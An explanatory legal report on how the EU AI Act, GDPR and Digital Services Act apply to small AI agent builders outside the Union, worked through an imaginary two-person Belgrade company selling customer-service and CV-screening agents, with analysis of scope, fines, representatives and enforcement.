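# How EU AI rules reach small agent builders outside the Union

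## Small agent builders outside the EU and the three laws that claim them

A company with no office, staff or bank account in the European Union can still fall under EU law if it serves people there. Three EU laws can apply in this way to companies that sell artificial intelligence products: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest technology companies have subsidiaries in the Union, which authorities can inspect and fine. Many AI agents come from much smaller companies, which build a product on somebody else's model and sell it over the internet to anyone who will pay. It is often fairly easy to say that EU law applies to such a company, but much harder to say what happens if the company ignores it.

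### Agents, wrappers and the companies around them

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools such as email, browsers or payment services. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the draft technical standards under it use "agent" as a legal term, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design. An agent still meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. It differs from a plain language model mainly because it operates other software and can change things outside the conversation, for instance by sending an email or moving money.

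An imaginary company of a few people in Belgrade, Serbia, outside the Union, sells a customer-service agent to online shops. A shopper in Lyon writes that her parcel never came. The company's software sends her message to a large language model, along with the shop's instructions and a list of the available tools. The model requests an order lookup. The software searches the shop's customer database and returns the result, which shows that the courier lost the parcel. The model then requests a refund, the software instructs the payment service to issue it, and the model drafts the answer that the shopper reads. If the case is unclear, the agent opens a ticket for a human employee. Nannini and colleagues list much the same actions for customer-service agents in general.

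Another company trained the model, and the Belgrade company pays for access to it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The Belgrade company wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the shop's systems and set limits on what it may do, such as a ceiling on refunds. A product built around another company's model is called a wrapper.

Several other parties are involved. The model company trains the model and charges for each request. The shop is the wrapper builder's business customer, and the shopper is the end user. A host rents out the servers the wrapper runs on. If the product also comes as a mobile app, an app store distributes it and may collect the money. These parties can all be in different countries, so a shopper in France may be dealing with a French shop, a Serbian wrapper, an American model and a server in Germany while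 knowing only about the shop.

The AI Act gives separate duties to three of these parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority. In the example, they are the model company, the Belgrade company and the shop. According to *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a firm that "encapsulates" existing AI software in its own product and offers it is a provider, so a small builder that does this has legal duties of its own even if another firm trained the model.

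The wrapper builder has to answer for a model it cannot inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model companies have most of the technical knowledge, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting in which the agent works. The model company cannot foresee every risk a particular set of tools will create. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the resulting flow of documents in hiring. The model company informs the software provider, the software provider gives instructions to the personnel department, and the department must be able to explain its decision to a rejected applicant. If the model company's information is incomplete, everyone after it is affected, including the applicant.

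### What the three laws regulate

The AI Act is modelled on EU product-safety law. It bans some practices outright and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are those for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. General-purpose AI models, the kind under most agents, have their own rules. The shop's agent would probably carry only a transparency duty. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious (Okoro and Radeljić, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, 2026). If the company adapted the same software to screen job applications, it would be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems now start later than first planned, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters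 into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the amending regulation to 27 July 2026. The risk-based approach remains, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act applies to a foreign company if it places a system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the Union.

The GDPR governs what organisations do with personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, such as the shopper's name, address, order history and complaint. An organisation needs a legal ground for using this data, must tell people what it does with it and must keep it secure. National data protection authorities can investigate, order changes and impose fines. A company outside the Union comes under the GDPR when its use of data relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, or to monitoring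 their behaviour there. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024) notes that the person only has to be in the Union, not live there. The law also extends to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The Digital Services Act covers companies that carry or store other people's content: internet access providers, hosts, and online platforms such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. It applies to a foreign company that offers such a service to users in the Union. Hosts and platforms must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove something. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union have further duties, mostly supervised by the European Commission. A customer-service agent on a shop's own website is mostly outside the Act, and Nannini and colleagues list the Act for such an agent only where it works on a platform.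 The Act probably affects a small builder more through app stores and hosts, which may have to remove an illegal product once they learn of it or risk liability.

### Making rules for conduct abroad, and enforcing them there

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel people to obey them. States have considerable power to make rules that apply outside their borders but almost no power to enforce them there.

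The usual authority on how far a state's power extends beyond its borders is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927 on its president's casting vote. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey had put a French national on trial. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, calls the case rather peculiar but finds that its principles still govern. On enforcement, the court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. On law-making, it left states "a wide measure of discretion". Kamminga thinks this second passage is too generous today, because in practice a state needs a sufficient connection with whatever it regulates.

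One accepted connection is a substantial effect at home, which allows a state to regulate conduct abroad. Many states apply their competition laws to foreign cartels on this ground, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains. Two states may regulate the same conduct at once, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which has priority. A Belgrade company can therefore be subject to both Serbian and EU law.

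The EU's claim may not be sound in every case. Kastlová thinks the GDPR's reach over foreign companies rests mainly on the effects principle. That principle requires a substantial effect, whereas the GDPR requires only that the company target people in the Union, and she concludes that the broad reach is "controversial at best". In its favour, she points out that several other states make similar claims in their own privacy laws, and that a company can now do from a distance what once required someone on the spot. The doubt seems greatest for the smallest companies. A company selling a wrapper to thirty customers in the Union may clearly target them, but its effect on the Union would be hard to call substantial. This doubt gives a foreign court or government that does not want to help enforce the law another reason to refuse.

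Enforcement is the harder obstacle. An EU authority cannot inspect an office in Belgrade without Serbia's consent. Kastlová, citing the data protection scholar Christopher Kuner, adds that the company's consent is not enough. The GDPR also limits each authority's powers to its own member state's territory.

Collecting money abroad is no easier. The Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for failing to appoint a representative in the Union, and then wanted to know how to collect it. Kastlová's report for the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, treats Locatefamily.com as an American company and concludes that the fine would very probably be unenforceable in the United States. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, most American states have adopted uniform laws that presume in favour of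 recognising foreign money judgments, but those laws exclude taxes, fines and penalties. Some mutual legal assistance treaties provide for enforcing fines, but Kastlová found none that would authorise it for a data protection fine. Assistance under the criminal treaties is available only where the breach would also be a crime.

American courts look at the purpose of a payment, so they are more likely to enforce an order to compensate than an order to punish. An Arizona court once recognised a foreign order to pay the costs of an investigation, and Kastlová suggests that authorities consider directing complainants to sue for their own damages. Rules differ in other countries, but she believes that most refuse to enforce foreign penalties unless a treaty provides for it.

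All of this concerns companies with no establishment, representative or assets in the Union. If the Belgrade company keeps money in a Vienna bank, an authority can pursue that money under local law. An authority can also turn to the shop in Lyon, or to an app store's European subsidiary, without enforcing anything abroad.

### Five steps from a rule to a result

Any enforcement against a foreign builder has to get through five steps.

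1. The law applies. The product and the company's dealings with the Union must meet the law's own test of scope.
2. Someone notices the product. This may be a regulator, but it may as easily be a journalist, a competitor or an unhappy user.
3. The authority identifies the operator and serves it with papers. A brand name and a web address are not enough, since an order needs a legal person and somewhere to send it.
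4. An authority or a court makes an order. It may demand information, a change to the product, a withdrawal from the market or a fine.
5. The order has effect. The company pays, changes the product or leaves, or another company in the chain cuts it off.

Lawyers spend most of their effort on the first step, and the difficulty of collecting fines arises at the last. The second and third get less attention, although a regulator that has never heard of a wrapper, or cannot find out who runs it, never reaches the question of jurisdiction. The process can also end early if a company corrects its product after a first letter, which means it has complied without any order. Even an unpaid fine may lead a company to stop serving the Union. It is useful to note the step at which each of the following cases stopped, and why.

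### Two expectations about small foreign firms

One expectation is that foreign companies will comply with EU rules to reach European customers, without officials having to enforce the rules abroad. Companies must meet European standards to sell there, and they often find it simpler to meet them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, called this the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

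*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions. The regulating state needs a large market, the institutions to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must gain more from a single standard than from separate versions for separate markets. Only this last condition explains why EU rules spread to the rest of the world. For a company in Belgrade deciding only whether to obey those rules within the Union, the first four matter.

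Bradford's account shows where the effect might fail. The Union's rules on scrapped vehicles hardly affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars there, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers adapted. She also says that a regulator must be able to shut out firms that do not comply. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says that few can afford to stay out of the Union, but she is speaking of "global companies". A wrapper builder may have most of its customers elsewhere, and a regulator cannot shut out a product it has not noticed. The Union's preference for strict rules could also change. Sinha (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda*, already writes of the Union's regulatory moral authority in the past tense.

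Market pressure could still reach very small firms. Okoro and Radeljić describe how EU customers pass their own obligations on to suppliers through procurement questionnaires, warranties and audit clauses, even where it is unclear whether the AI Act covers the supplier. The shop in Lyon might refuse to buy without these documents. Their evidence is legal analysis and worked scenarios from four African countries, so it shows that customers can pass on obligations this way but gives little indication of how often they do. The pressure should also be weaker for agents sold directly to consumers, who do not send questionnaires.

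The opposite expectation is that a small firm with nothing in the Union can ignore its rules. *Why the GDPR is a threat to a free internet*, an undated essay on a personal website, recommends this to anyone without assets in the European Economic Area. It argues on moral grounds that if every country claimed authority over every website its residents could open, site owners would need legal advice before admitting visitors from anywhere, and smaller countries would be locked out. It also makes the practical argument that the EU has no real means of acting against people outside its territory except blocking their sites, which the essay expects to work badly. It still says site owners should give users many of the same rights, because doing so is right.

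The essay overstates the law, since a visit from a European does not by itself bring a website under the GDPR. But some scholars support its practical point. Kastlová quotes Kuner's view that the rule serves to put foreign companies on notice rather than to threaten a high risk of enforcement. Another scholar, Dan Svantesson, uses the term "bark jurisdiction". Both accept that a rule nobody can enforce may still matter to a company's reputation, though this matters less for a company whose customers don't know who made the product.

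The advice to ignore the EU also dates from an argument about websites. A person can run a website with little help, so a foreign state can do little more than block it. An agent stops working if the model company closes the builder's account, and it may lose its customers if an app store removes it. Those companies often do have offices and money in the Union.

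## The AI Act applied to a small company in Belgrade

The imaginary company in Belgrade has two founders and a worldwide turnover of €600,000 a year. It has no office, staff or money in the Union. It uses an American company's model and sells two products to German firms. The first is the customer-service agent. The second reads job applications, scores each applicant against the vacancy and gives the personnel department a ranked list. The customers are also imaginary, and the figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

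### Whether the Act applies

*Article 2 Scope*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces Article 2 of the AI Act, which sets the Act's scope, and its recitals. Two grounds in the article matter for the company. Point (a) covers any provider that places an AI system on the Union market or puts it into service there, wherever the provider is based. Point (c) covers providers and deployers based outside the Union if someone uses their system's output in the Union.

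The German sales fall under point (a). Placing a system on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the Union for the first time, in the course of business. The Belgrade company does this when it signs a contract with a firm in Hamburg and gives the staff a login. The software may run on a server in Virginia, but the Hamburg firm uses it in Germany. A free trial would also count, because the definition of a provider includes those who supply a system free of charge. *The ‘Bouncing Ball’ Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024), a study of employers under the Act, quotes this definition.

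Point (c) is meant to stop evasion. Recital 22, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, describes a company in the Union that contracts work out to a firm abroad. The foreign firm runs an AI system there and sends back the output, so nobody supplies the system itself in the Union. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that someone uses the output there. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. A builder who never intended any use in the Union could therefore argue that point (c) does not apply, but could not safely rely on that argument.

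### A German who finds the site, and a Serbian who forwards the result

Suppose a firm in Leipzig finds the company's website through a search engine. The site is in English, the prices are in dollars, and the company has never advertised in Germany. The firm subscribes by card.

The AI Act has no express rule on whether a seller must have aimed at the Union. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product checks, also applies to AI systems, and it treats an online offer as a supply to the Union market if the seller directs its activities to a member state. The Belgrade company could argue that it directed nothing at Germany. That argument is fair while the Leipzig firm is only reading the site, but much weaker once the company has accepted the subscription and sends a monthly invoice to a German address. Even if the argument succeeded, the Leipzig firm would be using the agent's output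 in Germany, which is enough for the Act to apply on the plain words of point (c). A builder who wants to stay outside the Act would do better to refuse German billing addresses than to rely on this argument.

The second case involves no sale in the Union. A staffing agency in Novi Sad, Serbia, buys the CV-screening agent, runs it on applicants for a client in Berlin and emails the ranked list to the client. Recital 22 gives nearly the same example. The agency is a deployer in a third country and its client uses the output in the Union, so the Act applies to the agency. On the wording of point (c), the Act also applies to the builder, who may not know about the Berlin client.

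Benedikt Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at Marburg, analyses point (c) in detail in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* and thinks it goes too far. He observes that the person who uses the output triggers the rule, while the provider bears most of the consequences. He argues that the principle of proportionality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights should excuse a provider who has done everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union, for example by building warnings into the system. This is his own proposal, and a builder who relied on it would need a court to accept it. It would help a builder with only Serbian customers more than the Belgrade company, which sells the same product in Hamburg and so could hardly tell the agency to keep it out of Germany.

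### The dispute over "used in the Union"

Lawyers disagree about what it means to use an output in the Union. One approach looks at who bears the risk, so an output is used in the Union if the system affects a person there. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the scope broadly. They list affected people in the Union as a further ground alongside the output rule, and they include models as well as systems whose output someone uses in the Union.

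Bartylla reads the article more narrowly on both points. Point (c) mentions only the output of an AI system, so in his view it does not reach a company that supplies only a model, and the wording supports him. Point (g) of Article 2 also mentions "affected persons that are located in the Union", but the European Parliament, which proposed that phrase, had limited it to systems already on the Union market. He finds no evidence that the legislators later meant it to widen the Act's reach.

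He proposes replacing the risk approach with a test applied in order of priority. If a system controls conditions in a physical place, such as the temperature in a server farm, its output is used in that place. Otherwise, if another EU law covers the same activity and addresses similar risks, the test uses that law's territorial scope. For instance, employment decisions fall under EU anti-discrimination law, and most uses of personal data fall under the GDPR. If no such law exists, the test uses the affected person's location.

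The two approaches lead to different results for a woman in Munich who applies for a job in Belgrade. If her prospective Serbian employer ranks her with the CV-screening agent, the risk approach treats the use as taking place in the Union because she is there. Under Bartylla's test, the Act probably does not apply, because an employer who merely receives an application for a Serbian job is not offering anything to people in the Union. If the job were in Berlin, the Act would apply to the employer under both approaches. Yusifli likewise considers employers abroad to be covered when they use high-risk systems on workers in the Union.

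Bartylla's test is less lenient for the customer-service agent. He puts systems that carry only transparency duties in his last group, where the affected person's location determines whether the Act applies, and he accepts that this extends EU law very far. If a Serbian shop used the agent to answer a shopper in Vienna, the Act would apply to both the shop and the builder. He would assess the intention of the deployer or user, because a provider generally does not care where the output goes. He thinks it should be enough that the user knows where it goes, as a shop does once it has entered a delivery address in Vienna.

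His second step seems the easiest to challenge, because nothing in the Act ties its scope to that of the GDPR or employment law. He defends it partly on the ground that it makes the rule predictable. That would help a small builder, but it does not show that the legislators intended it. Until a court rules, a cautious builder has to assume that the broader reading applies.

### Provider of a system or provider of a model

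Under any interpretation, the Act covers the company because of its German sales, but only as the provider of a system. The duties of a model provider stay with the American company, because writing instructions for the model or connecting it to a customer database does not change the model itself. Nannini and colleagues explain that a model provider must document the model, respect EU copyright law in training it and publish a summary of the training data.

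Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on new examples, such as several thousand past job applications with the recruiters' verdicts. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes becomes the provider of a model only if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original training.

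No two-person company will get near the one-third threshold for a large model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and one third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2.3 million hours to perform that many. At an assumed rent of €2 an hour, this would cost about €4.6 million, nearly eight times the company's turnover. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that computation.

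Reaching the one-third threshold costs less with a small model that anyone can download. If the original training took 10²³ operations, a third of that would cost about €46,000 on the same assumptions. A builder who switched from the API to such a model and heavily retrained it could pass the threshold without noticing.

Nannini and colleagues mention that critics find the threshold both too narrow and too wide. A little training can remove a model's safeguards while staying far below it, and a great deal of harmless training can exceed it. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could apply a different criterion.

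If the Belgrade company became a provider of a general-purpose model, its maximum fine would be 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, an official page on the Act. The relief for small firms in Article 99, which limits the company's fine for most breaches to €18,000, would not apply. The Commission would be unlikely to fine two people €15 million.

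### What the American company has to hand over

From December 2027, the builder of a CV-screening agent must show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, but much of that depends on a model the builder cannot inspect. Article 25 of the Act is meant to address this problem, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthened that article.

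Paragraph 4 is the part that fits a wrapper. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must set out in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The amended text lists "AI model" among the things supplied, so the paragraph clearly covers a company that sells access to a model. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a company that publishes a model for anyone to download would sign an agreement with each builder.

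Paragraph 2 would apply if the Belgrade company had instead bought a finished chatbot and turned it into a CV screener. The company would then become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider would have to help it. Under the amended paragraph, that help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4 contains no such exception, so as the Act is written, a builder who starts from a bare model has a stronger claim to information than one who adapts a finished product.

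A breach of either paragraph can now lead to a fine. This gives the American company a reason to take the duty seriously, but a customer with a turnover of €600,000 has no power to negotiate, so the written agreement will probably be the American company's standard terms. Those terms could forbid use in recruitment, and the builder would then risk losing its account by selling the product.

The amending law postponed Article 25, so the builder cannot rely on it before 2 December 2027. Even then, paragraph 4 will give the builder little help with its customer-service agent, because the agent is not high-risk. For that product, the builder depends on the documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must give to companies that build on the model.

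### What each product requires, and from when

The customer-service agent falls under Article 50, on transparency. The CV-screening agent falls under Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, whose employment entry includes filtering applications. This holds even if a recruiter makes the final decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports the Commission's view that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences a decision made by a person. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes. An agent that scores applicants on their education and work history profiles them, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

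The duties start on different dates.

| From | Customer-service agent | CV-screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | No prohibited practices; support for staff's understanding of AI | The same |
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; mark generated content if the product is new | The same, if the agent chats with applicants or writes to them |
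| 2 December 2026 | Mark generated content if the product was on the market before August | The same, if the agent generates content |
| 2 December 2027 | Nothing further | All high-risk duties, including a representative in the Union |

The prohibitions have little effect on either product as described. The ban on systems for sexual deepfakes, also in force since 2 December 2026, has no effect on them. Yusifli points to the ban on inferring people's emotions in the workplace, which would apply if the company added video interviews and scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities "particularly relevant" to agents. A customer-service agent that wore down elderly shoppers until they gave up a refund might fall under these bans.

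The duty to disclose falls on the builder. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's note on the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, lists AI agents among the systems covered and says that people must get the disclosure clearly and no later than the start of the interaction. The exception for obvious cases depends on what a reasonably well-informed and observant person would realise, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. One line at the top of the chat window should be enough, so this is one of the easiest duties in the Act to meet.

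The marking duty is less clear. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin. A reply to a shopper is generated text, but Nannini and colleagues mention marking for sales and marketing agents and not for customer-service agents, so specialists may not all expect it in a chat about a lost parcel. If the duty applies, the company's grace period ended this week.

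From December 2027 the company must meet many more requirements for its CV-screening agent. It must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and an assessment that the product conforms to the Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets small firms use a simplified form for the documentation and a simpler quality system, but they must still cover the same subjects.

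The same regulation contains an exemption that may help the company more than the delay does. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, if the company has lawfully supplied a single unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A product intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change.

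A builder that depends on an API may not be able to use this for long, because model companies withdraw old versions and the builder must then move to another model. Replacing the model that does the scoring would probably count as a significant change. A builder that runs a downloaded model on its own server can leave the whole system unchanged, but its product will become more outdated every month.

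The customer-service agent could also become high-risk by accident. If the Hamburg firm starts feeding it job applications, the firm changes the agent's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The Belgrade company should still say in its contracts and instructions that the agent is not for recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not protect the provider of a general-purpose system if its other materials suggest that high-risk uses are feasible. The disclaimer could therefore fail if the company's website says the agent helps "every department, from sales to HR".

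### The representative in the Union

A provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before making a high-risk system available there. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives 2 December 2027 as the date this requirement starts for Annex III systems. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years and deals with the authorities. Yusifli adds that the representative can end the mandate if the provider breaks the rules.

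Article 22 does not require a representative for the customer-service agent, because it mentions only high-risk systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82* starts more broadly, referring to foreign providers' AI systems in general and saying that "under all circumstances" a person in the Union should be able to give authorities the necessary information. But its last sentence returns to high-risk systems, and the recital cannot create a duty that the article does not contain.

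Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 probably does not fill the gap. Its Article 4 requires someone in the Union to answer for a product, who may be the manufacturer, an importer, a representative or a company that handles storage and dispatch. But the article applies only to products under the laws it lists, which include those on toys and radio equipment. The AI Act does not appear to be on that list, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. One could argue that the AI Act brings in the whole of Regulation 2019/1020, because it applies that regulation to AI systems, but the closed list makes this argument difficult. The Act's recitals also mention the general product safety law as a safety net, but that law covers consumer products and suits software sold to businesses poorly.

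Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore does not require the company to appoint a representative in the Union for either product. A German authority with a question about one of them can write to the company in Belgrade or ask the customer.

After that date, failing to appoint a representative will itself be a breach, and an easy one to prove. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes it as formal non-compliance, which obliges the authorities to restrict or prohibit the system if the provider does not fix the problem. He also notes that representatives can be fined themselves. A careful representative will therefore want to see the documentation before accepting a two-person company as a client, and may charge more to cover the risk.

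### The maximum fines

Article 99 of the AI Act has three levels of fine, according to *Article 99*, a guide to the Act by the software firm INNOQ. Each level has a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized enterprise.

| Breach | Large company: the higher of | Belgrade company: the lower figure |
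|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €42,000 |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €18,000 |
| Wrong or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €6,000 |

The amounts on the right are 7%, 3% and 1% of €600,000. The limit applies to each fine, so fines for several breaches could together exceed it.

Whether a Serbian firm gets this protection depends on who counts as a small enterprise. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the thresholds as fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Since July the Act has defined the term by reference to a 2003 Commission recommendation, and the definition in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 contains no condition about where the firm is located. The regulation's recitals state that most "Union companies" are small, which hints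 that the legislators had EU firms in mind, but under recital 21 of the Act, the rules should apply without discrimination to providers inside and outside the Union. The Serbian firm should qualify. It could lose the protection if a large group bought it, because the recommendation counts the staff and turnover of linked companies.

A fine of €18,000 is about eleven days' turnover. A quality management system, a conformity assessment and a representative may well cost more, and the authority would still have to collect the fine in Serbia. A founder who looked only at the fines would have little reason to comply. An order that keeps the product off the German market would do more harm than the fine, at least to a company that earns most of its income there.

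### The German customer

The Hamburg firm, by contrast, is a deployer with its seat in the Union, so point (b) of Article 2 covers it. German authorities can inspect its offices and collect from its bank account.

The deployer's duties for the CV-screening agent start in December 2027, as do the builder's. According to Yusifli, a deployer must arrange human oversight, monitor how the system works, make sure its input data are representative, keep the logs, and inform workers and their representatives when the system will be used on them. A rejected applicant can ask the deployer to explain the decision. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority.

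The firm cannot do most of this without the builder in Belgrade, which has to supply instructions on what a competent overseer should look for, logs that the firm's staff can retrieve, and some explanation of why one applicant ranked above another. If the builder has not produced these, the firm breaks the law by using the product as delivered.

The customer also faces a much larger maximum fine than the builder. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* lists breaches of a deployer's duties among the offences that carry the middle level of fine. Suppose the Hamburg firm has 2,000 employees and a turnover of €400 million. Its maximum fine is €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover (€12 million). This is more than 800 times the builder's maximum. A German firm small enough for the lower of the two figures to apply, with a turnover of €20 million, would still face up to €600,000. The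 personnel department therefore has good reason to ask for the builder's documents before it signs.

Under the definition Yusifli quotes, an importer is someone in the Union who places on the market a system bearing the name of a company in a third country. A Munich software house that resold the CV-screening agent to other employers under the Belgrade company's name would be an importer, but a customer that only used the agent would not. Before selling a high-risk system, an importer must make sure that it conforms to the Act, including by checking that the provider has carried out the assessment, drawn up the documentation and appointed a representative. If the software house sold the agent under its own brand instead, Article 25 would make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. In either case, it could not safely take on the agent unless the Belgrade company had done the compliance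 work.

This is probably the strongest pressure the Act puts on the Belgrade company. It applies even if no fine is collected in Serbia and no official has heard of the product. It can also start before the high-risk duties do, because a firm that signs a three-year contract today will still be using the agent when those duties begin.

Relying on buyers to ask about compliance works much less well for the customer-service agent. The main duty there, telling shoppers that they are dealing with an AI system, falls on the builder. The shop that deploys the agent risks little under the AI Act if the notice is missing, so it may never ask. Some buyers of the CV-screening agent will not ask either, because they do not know that the rules apply to them or because they are content with a clause in which the builder promises to comply and to cover any loss. A company with two founders and a turnover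 of €600,000 could pay little of a €15 million fine.

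## Who enforces the AI Act against small foreign builders

Most enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. From that day, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI models, could enforce the rules on those models, and companies had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. An authority can therefore already enforce the Belgrade company's disclosure duty, but not yet the high-risk rules for its CV-screening agent. The responsible authority depends on who made the model.

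### How Article 75 divides the work

The Act splits the supervision of AI systems between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that the Union's own institutions use. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment, changed how Article 75 divides supervision between the AI Office and the national authorities.

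Under the new text, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the company that built it also developed the general-purpose model it runs on. Companies in the same undertaking, roughly the same corporate group, count as one company, so a model developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its agent into a subsidiary. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National authorities enforce the rules for all other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

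Recital 31 gives coherence as the main reason. The Commission already has exclusive power over models, so it should also supervise the systems the same companies build on them. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and many of those that police forces and banks provide.

An independent wrapper has no such central supervisor. Suppose the American company that supplies the Belgrade company's model starts selling its own customer-service agent, and that both agents use the same model and tools and give shoppers the same answers. The American company would answer to the central supervisor in Brussels for its agent, while the Belgrade company would answer to the national authorities in whichever of the 27 member states it sold in. Supervision of CV-screening agents would be split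 the same way, because recruitment is not among the exceptions.

| Company and product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Model company, for its own agent | AI Office |
| Belgrade company, for an agent on the same model | National authorities |
| Belgrade company, after the model company has bought it | AI Office |
| Belgrade company, for an agent built into a very large marketplace | AI Office |
| Hamburg firm, for its use of either company's agent | German authority |

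The last row follows from Article 75, under which the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. The result is odd in the fourth row, where the AI Office would supervise the two founders in Belgrade while a national authority would supervise the marketplace that deploys their agent.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* mentions that Google Play is a very large platform, but an agent that people only download from it is probably not "integrated into" the store. If it were, the AI Office would be responsible for almost every agent with a mobile app, and the rule leaving independent wrappers to the member states would have little effect.

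Having many supervisors matters most where the rules leave room for judgment. A German authority might accept "virtual assistant" as sufficient disclosure, while a French one might not. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS expects some unpredictability during the first years for this reason, but hopes that common guidelines and the Act's procedure for settling disagreements will resolve most of it. Two founders cannot employ lawyers to follow practice in all 27 member states, as a large company can.

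Complaints follow the same division. The AI Office has an online complaint tool, but PPC Land reports that complaints about systems outside the Office's competence go to national authorities through whatever mechanism each state has set up. A separate channel lets builders such as the Belgrade company complain that their model supplier has broken the Act, for example by withholding documentation. The company would have to sign the complaint, and the supplier could obtain access to the file, so a builder that depends on one supplier's API would think carefully before complaining.

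### Which state acts when the builder has no address in the Union

Neither the AI Act nor the law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, names a lead state for a company with no establishment or representative in the Union. Regulation 2019/1020 makes each authority responsible for products available in its own territory, including those sold online. Any state where the Belgrade company has customers, currently only Germany, can therefore act. If the company also sold to a shop in Lyon, the French authority could open its own case about the same agent.

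The rule on output used in the Union is hard for national authorities to enforce. If a Serbian shop uses the agent to answer a shopper in Vienna, the Act may well apply, and Austria is the obvious state to act. But nobody has sold the agent in Austria, so an order to withdraw it from the Austrian market would achieve nothing. The Austrian authority would have to demand a change to the product or a fine, and both the shop and the builder are in Serbia.

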